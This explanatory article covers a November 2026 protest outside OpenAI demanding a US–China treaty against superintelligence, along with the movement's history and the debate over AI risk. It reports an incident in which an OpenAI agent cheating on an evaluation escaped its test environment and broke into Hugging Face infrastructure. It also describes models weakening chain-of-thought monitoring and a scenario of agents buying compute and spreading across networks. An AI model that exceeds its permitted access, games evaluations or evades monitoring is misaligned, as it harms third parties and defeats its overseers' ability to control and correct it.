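# The November 2026 Stop The AI Race protest at OpenAI and its demand for a US–China AI treaty

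## Background: superintelligence, the companies building AI and the two governments

On Saturday, 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They demanded that the United States and China negotiate a treaty against the development of superintelligence. The movement Stop The AI Race called the protest, which took place five days before Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to the Greek news site Skai.gr (*«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026).

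### The terms of the demand

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. A system that outperformed the best people at mathematics, programming, persuasion, military planning and laboratory science would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if not all of them, and that its exact level gets harder to judge as it overtakes people in more fields. This is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a system may already be a threat while experts are still arguing over whether it meets the definition.

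A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 was the flagship model of the American company Anthropic until its successor, Fable 5, arrived in June 2026. OpenAI advanced the frontier again in early September when it released GPT-6 Astra.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations in total. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI acted on this around 2017 by seeking far more computing power than it had planned to use. New algorithms have helped too, but he sees them largely as discoveries made along the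 way.

An AI race is a competition in which companies or countries each speed up for fear that another will get ahead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The same logic applies between the United States and China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that same week (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

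A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed one that required both to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Joint statements by two presidents, company promises, and standing dialogues, such as the one on advanced AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026, are not treaties.

### The companies and their governments

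Four American developers matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Anthropic makes Claude, and its founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. It has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading companies, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a large financial interest in staying ahead. In September both were preparing to sell shares to the public, at reported valuations of more than $1 trillion for OpenAI and close to $2 trillion for Anthropic (Nolan).

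China has more leading AI developers than the United States, and the leading ones change more often. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese developers. Among the best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The United States restricts the sale of high-end AI chips to China, and according to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese firms have responded with dozens of open models that run on "good enough" technology. Many of these are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can download, adapt and run it. Restraint is harder to arrange as a result, because a promise from one Chinese company would leave dozens of others free to carry on, and nobody can recall a model once its weights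 are public.

Neither government has treated the danger as a reason to slow down. In *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (September 2026), the Associated Press described both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI regulation, Axios notes, and Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. It also presents China's open models as a source of industrial strength, which gives Beijing an economic reason to keep releasing them.

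### How far the Chinese models trailed

By November 2026 the best Chinese models were probably four to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and what they measured. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

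In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these figures. It beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios concluded that China had "erased" the American lead, but the evidence was weaker than that claim. In Arena's broader text ranking, Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already replaced. Chinese models' cyber abilities have improved since early 2025 but have consistently stayed behind those of American models, according to CAISI data that The Decoder reported. The same article gives a British institute's estimate that open models in general are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

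Other estimates of the gap vary. A Mozilla report found that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That percentage does not convert into months, and a few points at the top of a test can take a long time to gain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected the gap to grow to as much as nine months because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

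These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so the gap between the laboratories may differ from the gap between their products.

Still, most of these estimates are well under a year. If the American companies stopped alone, the Chinese ones could plausibly reach the same point within months. But if much of their speed comes from distilling American models, they would slow down too.

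### The fear of losing control

The protesters mainly worry that people could lose control of an AI system more capable than themselves. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described one way this might happen, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quotes him as saying that a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

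The main reason to take this seriously is how developers make these systems. A conventional program does what its programmers wrote, but a frontier model, Pachocki writes, is "grown more than designed." The developer repeats a simple optimization step a vast number of times, and nobody can fully describe the overall behavior of the resulting system. Researchers use the word alignment for the problem of getting such a system to try to do the right thing by human standards. They can reward good behavior in the situations they include in training, but they cannot be sure it will carry over to situations they did not foresee, and a more capable system will meet more of those.

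Pachocki describes two common methods of alignment training and a weakness in each. One rewards the model for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covered. The other has the model draw on examples of good conduct in its initial training text. This can fail under later training on very hard objectives, because the model may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to favor whatever achieves the goal.

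Developers therefore also monitor what a model does and, where possible, how it reasons. OpenAI's main method has been to read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. The company tries not to train on that reasoning directly, so that training does not reward the model for hiding anything in it. But Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise; they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. People can notice and correct the failures of a weak system, but if a system is smarter than its supervisors, they may not notice its failures or may be unable to intervene.

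Researchers who doubt the fear point mainly to evidence that more capable models have so far tended to behave better. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models follow their users' intentions more closely most of the time, though the consequences are worse when they don't. Pachocki writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies also hope to use capable models to work out how to make later ones safe.

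The usual reply is that this evidence comes from models people can still check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode", because the models are not really superhuman yet. According to the same article, parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers had feared. The two camps disagree about overseeing systems smarter than the overseers, which has not been tested, and good behavior by today's models cannot settle that disagreement.

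Sceptics' estimates of the risk are not always reassuring either. Transformer cites a range for existential risk from the researcher Dalrymple that starts at 5%. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and the survey predates every model discussed here.

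### How the fear reached a wide public

Until the summer of 2026, most of this argument took place among specialists. Then, in July, while OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models under controlled conditions, an agent left its test environment, reached the internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a startup whose platform hosts AI models. FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as "an unprecedented cyber incident". Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

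The agent was still pursuing the goal its makers had set, but by means that nobody had approved. Pachocki later pointed out that the agents did not try to deceive people into giving them access, but ignored other limits that the spirit of their training should have covered. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure, in which an AI does not apply what it learned in training to a new situation. In this case the failure was small in scale and the damage was limited. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

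Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models within about a week, and both companies paused some of their testing. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill cites the Hugging Face incident and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. That month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

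Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, three days after the release of Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training more capable models with more compute. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He was not asking anyone to stop for good. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thought that the world would need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI.

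Some critics doubted that the company meant it. Pachocki had named third-party auditors among those who could enforce the standards. According to Axios, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores objected that OpenAI had tried to weaken or block plans in Massachusetts and elsewhere to make such audits compulsory.

Coxon resigned two days after the essay appeared. He had done research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept going anyway. He told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

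Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

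Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon had left out the essential question of what the public was supposed to do. Coxon had urged fellow researchers to "call for different conditions".

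## What happened on 14 November 2026

Two months after Coxon resigned, Stop The AI Race protested at OpenAI and called on the US and Chinese presidents to agree to an AI treaty. The protesters planned to gather at noon at OpenAI's headquarters, 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco's Mission Bay district, and then march about two miles to the Veterans Building on Van Ness Avenue.

### The gathering outside OpenAI

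The count of about 150 people, the slogans and the quotations from the crowd all come from one Greek-language report by Skai.gr, which drew on a correspondent for the French news agency AFP.

The crowd was small, even for this cause. In July, a march from the same building to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew hundreds, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a picture report for the local news site Mission Local. Public attention to the risks of AI had grown a great deal between the two protests. Coxon's post alone had drawn about a million views for every person who stood outside OpenAI in November. Viewing a post takes little effort, and most of those readers lived nowhere near San Francisco, but the surge of interest in September did not lead to a bigger protest in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters.

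Michaël Trazzi, who founded the movement and organized the protest, told the crowd he feared that American and Chinese companies would soon develop AI "so intelligent that it could kill every one of you, including me". This combines a forecast about timing with a claim about danger. Many researchers expect very capable systems soon but think people will be able to control them. Others take the danger seriously but think it is further off. Trazzi's case for acting before the Shenzhen meeting depends on both claims, because a distant danger would leave time for later summits.

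Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, gave the reason for asking two governments rather than one company: whoever slows down alone hands the lead to a rival. (Skai.gr prints his name in Greek letters, which do not distinguish Zack from Zac or Zak.)

Protesters chanted "Hit the brakes, slow the pace, we don't want an AI race" and "We don't want a robot war". Both chants are translated back from Greek, so the original words may have differed slightly, though the rhyme of "pace" and "race" suggests that the first is close. One sign said that nobody wins a race toward a cliff, and another called AI a weapon of mass destruction.

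The slogans express at least two different fears. One is that people will use AI as a weapon and governments will fight each other with robots. Trazzi was talking about a system that might kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it. The sign about the cliff fits his argument best, since its message is that the race itself is dangerous, whoever is ahead. The difference matters for a treaty because a shared fear of losing control gives countries a reason to stop together, while fear of each other's weapons gives them a reason to want better ones. A ban on superintelligence would also do little about military robots, which armies can build with much weaker AI.

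The Veterans Building was a fitting place to end a march for a treaty, because delegates from 50 countries signed the United Nations Charter there in June 1945. The route comes from the march's publicity, so it shows what the organizers planned. It is unclear how many of the 150 people walked the whole way.

### What the protesters asked for

According to Skai.gr, the protesters demanded that the leaders of the United States and China negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence.

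A ban on superintelligence is narrower than what the protesters chanted. Taken literally, it would let every company continue at full speed until it came close to the forbidden level, and it would not affect ChatGPT or today's other products. The protesters chanted "Slow the pace," which would affect the models that companies are training now. Supporters could reasonably reply that the line is hard to locate, so a ban would have to slow development well before it. But then most of the work in such a treaty would be deciding where to stop, which the protesters' demand leaves open.

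StopAI, a separate San Francisco group that wants to end the development of advanced AI, also advertised the march. Its announcement listed many more concerns, including data centers, jobs, schools, military use, biology labs and legal action against AI companies.

The main practical difference between the two lists is who could act on them. Only national governments can conclude a treaty, and this one needs both the US and China. If either refuses, the protesters have nobody else to ask. Most of StopAI's subjects have more local decision-makers. Local and state authorities have a say over where companies build data centers, school boards can decide what pupils use in class, and courts can hear lawsuits without any politician's agreement. Protesters could still pursue these subjects the week after the 14 November march, even if they heard nothing useful from Shenzhen.

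Local victories would not necessarily slow the race. A company that cannot build a data center in one county may build it in another, or abroad, and keeping chatbots out of a school does not affect the training of the next frontier model. Supporters would also have to agree with more demands on the longer list. A parent who wants superintelligence banned may be happy for a child to learn algebra from an AI tutor, and an engineer at an AI company might support a treaty but not lawsuits against their employer. Both could support Stop The AI Race's single demand.

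The lists do overlap on data centers. Companies train frontier models in very large data centers, so limiting their size could support a treaty and also help neighbors who object to the noise or the electricity bills.

### Whether the two groups marched together

Skai.gr names only Stop The AI Race as the organizer. StopAI also advertised the march. It may have planned the march jointly with Stop The AI Race, or it may have invited its own followers to the other group's event and added its own demands. The second seems more likely, because joint organizers would normally agree on their demands, but this is a guess. Either way, it would be a mistake to attribute StopAI's whole list to all 150 people.

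A StopAI press release from July 2025 announced a two-hour protest at the same address, 1455 3rd Street, on a Friday afternoon, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Fortune (2026) reported that one of the group's founders, Reichstadter, held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025 he was in the county jail, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. A month earlier, a member of StopAI's defense team had served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena during a stage appearance in San Francisco.

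This history is one reason to distinguish the two groups, whose names are easy to confuse. A reader who mixes them up could think that the people who want a treaty also defy court orders, or that StopAI would be satisfied with a treaty on superintelligence alone.

### The marches in other cities

The first march of the day was due to start in Paris at 11 a.m. local time, which is 2 a.m. in San Francisco. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that Pause IA, the French branch of the volunteer movement PauseAI, called for people to join the march. Stop The AI Race, an organizer of the San Francisco protest, was a partner in the Paris event.

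L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a notice on a French activist calendar, sets out the timetable:

| Time | Plan |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | Gather near the US embassy, at the Place de la Concorde |
| 11:30 | March along the Seine to the Alma |
| 12:00 | Gather near the Chinese embassy, on Avenue George V |
| 12:20 | March to the Trocadéro |
| 12:40 | Final gathering on the Parvis des Droits de l'Homme, facing the Eiffel Tower |

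Marchers were to stop at the embassy of each country that had to agree to the treaty and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The organizers cited that history as the site's significance. San Francisco's march was also due to end at a landmark of the United Nations' early years. This may be a coincidence, but both endpoints suit a movement that wants governments to sign a written agreement.

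The Paris protest was arguably better aimed, because the demand was for governments and embassies report to their governments. OpenAI cannot sign a treaty on behalf of the United States, let alone China. But OpenAI's connection to the demand is easy to see, since the company makes the best-known AI product in the world and is trying to build what the protesters want banned.

The French wording also differed a little. The organizers called for a treaty in the notice's title and asked Trump and Xi to conclude an agreement to stop the AI "arms race", but they did not mention superintelligence. An agreement to stop a race could take many forms, including a cap on computing power or a promise by each side to go no faster than the other, and some of these would fall well short of a ban. The organizers may simply have wanted plain language for a poster. Still, French and Californian marchers could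 have had different ideas of what would count as success.

The same notice lists marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for that Saturday. Organizers had also announced marches in Toronto and Montreal. If all the marches went ahead, they took place in six cities in three countries, none of them in China. AFP's figure of about 150 covers San Francisco alone. It is unclear whether the other marches took place as planned or how many people joined them, so a worldwide total can't be reliably estimated. The Paris organizers evidently worried about turnout, because they told readers it was "very important" for many people to come and asked them to share the registration link.

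### OpenAI's position and the press

It is also unclear whether OpenAI, the police or city officials responded to the protest. OpenAI's general position was already public and was closer to the protesters' than their choice of venue might suggest. In September, Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He and Anthropic's chief executive were calling on the United States to coordinate with China to slow and pace AI development.

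Altman and the protesters both wanted a deal between the US and Chinese presidents. Altman wanted it to pace development, so that superintelligence would arrive later and perhaps more safely, while the protesters wanted a treaty under which nobody develops it. The protesters could also object that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and begun training a stronger model in the weeks before he spoke. His defenders would answer with Davis's own point. This is awkward for the protesters, because OpenAI can use their best argument for a treaty as its best excuse for continuing without one.

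The protest was small and confined to one city, but a wire service and a date close to the summit helped it gain some international reach. Skai.gr had its article online by 8:43 on Sunday morning in Athens, when it was still Saturday night in San Francisco. In France, Boero had written about the Paris march for the technology site Clubic eight days in advance and noted the symbolism of walking from one embassy to the other.

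Skai.gr put a summary by its own AI tool at the top of its article. The summary softened Trazzi's warning that AI could kill everyone present into a fear that it might prove dangerous to human life.

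## The Stop The AI Race movement and how its demand changed

Trazzi's demand was much smaller fourteen months before he called on the US and Chinese presidents to agree a treaty. He went on hunger strike then to get a single public statement from the head of one company.

### Michaël Trazzi and the hunger strike

Trazzi comes from Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and was 29 when he began his hunger strike at Google DeepMind's London office in early September 2025. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked as an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him, he recalled that AI systems "weren't particularly dangerous" in 2019. He later moved into media, with a podcast, a YouTube channel,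 short films and a documentary on American AI policy.

Through the podcast he heard some of the arguments his own movement would face. Before the 2024 US election he interviewed Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, they discussed what to ask of OpenAI and whether the United States could safely pause because China would not be racing yet. That case for an American pause was much harder to make by 2026, when Chinese models were less than a year behind.

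Trazzi worried most about AI that could do AI research. He thought models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Business Insider essay defines as AI that can perform any economically valuable task a human can. In his view, the real danger would come when such a system could build more powerful successors without human oversight.

Trazzi went to DeepMind in support of Guido Reichstadter, the StopAI founder who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic. A second man, Denys, flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. Trazzi's opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. But he specifically asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say the company would release no more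 frontier models if the other frontier laboratories also stopped. If enough leaders said so publicly, he said in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), "then you get global coordination around a pause."

Some other people worried about AI had doubts about the strike. Mikhail Samin, who debated it with Trazzi online, argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that no AI company would give in to a handful of outsiders. He called the strike "vibe-protesting". Trazzi replied that he had never cast Hassabis as a villain and was asking only for something consistent with Hassabis's own statements about safety. He also said that Google and DeepMind employees had approached him in the street to offer support.

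Samin was right about the immediate result, because the strike ended without the statement. In January 2026 Trazzi answered Samin with a 22-minute documentary, and pointed to press coverage and support inside DeepMind (*The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi 2026). Later that month Hassabis said something close to what Trazzi had asked for. It is hard to know whether the strike influenced him, since he had talked about AI risk for years and an interviewer could have asked him the question anyway.

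### How a conditional pause was supposed to work

In 2026 Trazzi made the same request of the whole industry under the name Stop The AI Race. The movement wanted the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to a conditional pause, under which each lab would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer credibly did the same.

If Hassabis made the promise first, DeepMind could keep working because its rivals would not have stopped. The campaigners would then go to OpenAI, where Altman could no longer say that DeepMind would never agree. If he promised too, they would press Anthropic and xAI, and eventually the Chinese developers. Once everyone had promised, each company would know that the others were willing, and they could negotiate what counts as stopping and when to start. At that point, Trazzi told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic,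 OpenAI, xAI*, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI."

Even if every company promises to pause, a pause may not begin. If four companies each promise to stop when the other three stop, they keep their word if all four stop, but also if all four carry on, because no company's condition has been met. A stronger version would have each company promise to stop as soon as the others have *made the same promise*, so that the last signature would start the pause automatically. The movement's phrase, that each laboratory will pause if the rest credibly do "the same", could mean either.

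Still, the demand had an unusual advantage for a protest because people inside the companies could agree with it. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because of its "elegance". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), he writes that a march against AI in general would not have drawn him, but this one had an objective that somebody "could conceivably" meet. In *You should come to The AI Protest*, a supporter made a similar case to AI company staff, telling them that their employers had already hinted at support for a pause in principle, so marching for one would not mean marching against the companies they worked for.

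### What the companies had already said

Hassabis came closest when, according to Stop The AI Race, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Trazzi put it more strongly, writing that Hassabis had "finally agreed" to pause if everyone else did. Trazzi had asked for a promise on behalf of DeepMind, but DeepMind belongs to Google, and Hassabis may not be able to commit Google by himself.

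Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. But OpenAI, xAI and dozens of Chinese developers were also competing, so Amodei was in effect giving his reason for not stopping.

The organizers also cited OpenAI's charter, which they summarized as a commitment to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to AGI. The charter, published in 2018, makes a narrower commitment. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a project that comes close to building AGI first, but only if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Keeping this promise would end the race between OpenAI and that project, but it would not pause development, because OpenAI would be helping the project build AGI.

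In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. Trazzi said this prompted his first march. Anthropic had promised to stop if the danger was great enough, whatever its competitors did, while Trazzi was asking it to stop only if they all stopped. A company that found a promise to stop alone too hard to keep might still agree to stop if its competitors did.

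By July, Anthropic had come some way toward doing so. Sloan quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, which says that if developers could verify that others around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Sloan read this as the movement's demand with a few added conditions. Trazzi objected to the word "expect", because a chief executive who expects to do something has not committed to it. He had a point, but the conditions matter at least as much. They could not be met until somebody had built a way to verify that developers had stopped, so Anthropic could continue development for years without contradicting itself.

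### The actions from March to October 2026

The movement's first march set off from Anthropic's office at noon on Saturday, 21 March. Two days earlier, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected about 140 people. Campbell, reporting for the local ABC station, saw "dozens" outside Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple hundred. One of the speakers, writing in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, remembered about 150. People join and leave a march that lasts all afternoon, so these figures may all be honest. The word "largest" in that title applies only to the United States, since PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers in London three weeks earlier.

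The organizers announced a second march for 27 June but held it on Saturday, 11 July, with 13 groups taking part. Trazzi expected about 200 people. Sloan described a marching band and estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds", and Mission Local also counted hundreds.

The next two actions were much smaller. On Tuesday, 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trazzi called a "rapid-response" march for that Thursday morning, scheduled to go from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall. KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, which was not a scheduled stop. On 20 October the group joined a national walkout organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions had launched in August. KQED's *Freeze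 AI Now* (2026) reports about two dozen people outside OpenAI, where Max Blair spoke for Stop The AI Race.

| Date | Place | Demand | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat. 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Chief executives commit to a conditional pause | "Dozens" (Campbell); a few dozen to a couple hundred (Transformer); about 150 (a speaker) |
| Sat. 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The same, with China also stopping | "Low hundreds" (Sloan); hundreds (Mission Local) |
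| Thu. 17 September | Dreamforce; OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall on the schedule | San Francisco declares an AI emergency and enforces a pause | About two dozen (KTVU) |
| Tue. 20 October | OpenAI, as part of a walkout in 50 cities and campuses | A freeze while Congress and the public set rules | About two dozen (KQED) |

The large marches were on Saturdays and the small ones on working days. That difference, along with the two days' notice in September, when public alarm about AI was at its height, is probably the main reason for the drop in turnout. The Saturday marches are therefore the fairest comparison for November's crowd, which was about as big as March's.

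### From chief executives to heads of state

Trazzi wanted global coordination from the beginning. What changed over the year was his view of who could bring it about.

In March he asked each company to stop if every other major laboratory "in the world" did. That already included Chinese laboratories, but in July he added China by name, in brackets, after the list of companies. The addition mattered because Altman can respond to a promise from Hassabis, but no American chief executive can get one from a country. A Chinese company's promise would also mean little if Beijing wanted the company to continue.

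The industry was reaching a similar conclusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported at the end of July that the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Some outsiders saw this as an excuse. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." Stop The AI Race had never argued this, because its demand assumed that a company would want its rivals to stop too.

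By September, the executives had moved close enough to Trazzi's position that asking them the same question again would probably have produced the same answer. In his notice for the 17 September march, he wrote that Amodei and Altman had both called for the government to step in, but that Washington had "yet to answer their calls". He therefore turned to San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors.

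By the movement's own logic, the demand for a pause inside the city limits was the weakest of the year. It dropped the condition that had made the original request so easy to defend, because it would have bound OpenAI and Anthropic but none of their rivals elsewhere. It made more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government, because an emergency declaration by the city would at least have drawn attention to federal silence.

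The treaty that the protesters demanded in November made the commitment conditional again, with the United States and China each accepting limits because the other had accepted them too. Governments can also force a company to stop even if it never promised to, which promises among companies cannot do. The organizers of PauseAI's London march had described the same sequence in February, when they called public support from chief executives a first step toward binding international regulation.

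But the movement made its demand harder to meet by directing it at heads of state. Hassabis could have met Trazzi's original request in one interview, whereas a treaty needs two rival governments and probably years of negotiation. Transformer argued in the spring that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations, and judged an international treaty "relatively unattainable". Most of the San Francisco marchers could cancel a ChatGPT subscription or try to persuade a friend who works at OpenAI, but none had comparable influence over Xi.

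### Who marched, and what the mix gains and costs

Most people in the March crowd thought AI was likely to escape control and kill everyone. The speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistics professor who talked about his children not having a future. Transformer described the marchers as earnest, mostly male and nearly all white, with signs that an outsider might struggle to follow. One marcher carried a sign demanding a pause from anyone not "consistently candid", a reference to the reason OpenAI's board gave for firing Altman in 2023.

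By July the alliance was broader. Trazzi passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's prediction that about half the crowd would come from "our conspiracy", meaning people already worried about extinction, and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". *You should come to The AI Protest* mentions nurses, artists and climate advocates, and warns newcomers that they will meet people who never use AI, or who have come because of water use or child safety. The organizers kept the conditional pause as the common demand.

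The simplest benefit of allying with other groups is more people. The speaker who wrote about the March protest thought that almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going, and that flyers had done little. If so, a movement drawn from one circle of friends soon runs out of people to recruit, and each allied group brings a new circle. The gain so far has been modest. With around 200 people in July, the 13 groups would have averaged about 15 each.

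Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, which joined the March coalition, thinks the larger gain is political. He told Transformer that people who fear extinction will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with others who have power of their own. A 2025 survey by Seismic partly supports this view. It found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The climate movement offers a precedent. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that tying distant warming to traffic pollution helped people grasp it.

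The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees with the idea of building a popular AI safety movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he traces the idea partly to frustration with an older strategy of persuading elites, which many safety advocates think is failing against industry lobbying. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects that a movement covering every AI issue will drop extinction first, since it is easier to rally people around limits on data centers or rules for children's chatbots.

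The October walkout lends some support to Leicht's view. KQED's reporter noted signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI more seriously. A law that satisfied them might do nothing about superintelligence. The broader appeal did not draw a broader crowd to OpenAI that day, but it did draw protesters in many cities that Stop The AI Race had never reached.

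The move to a treaty may also have made the coalition harder to hold together. A pause in frontier development would weaken the case for building new data centers now, so people who object to a data center near their homes have a practical reason to support a pause. A ban on superintelligence alone would help them much less.

### How it differs from StopAI and PauseAI

The three groups share members, speakers and sometimes a march, but they disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed* explains that StopAI's founding principle is that superintelligence is inherently too dangerous to build, while PauseAI opposes building it until someone can do so safely. StopAI wants governments to ban AGI permanently because it believes no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever. Stop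 The AI Race's original demand took no side, so a chief executive could have accepted it while hoping to build superintelligence later and more slowly.

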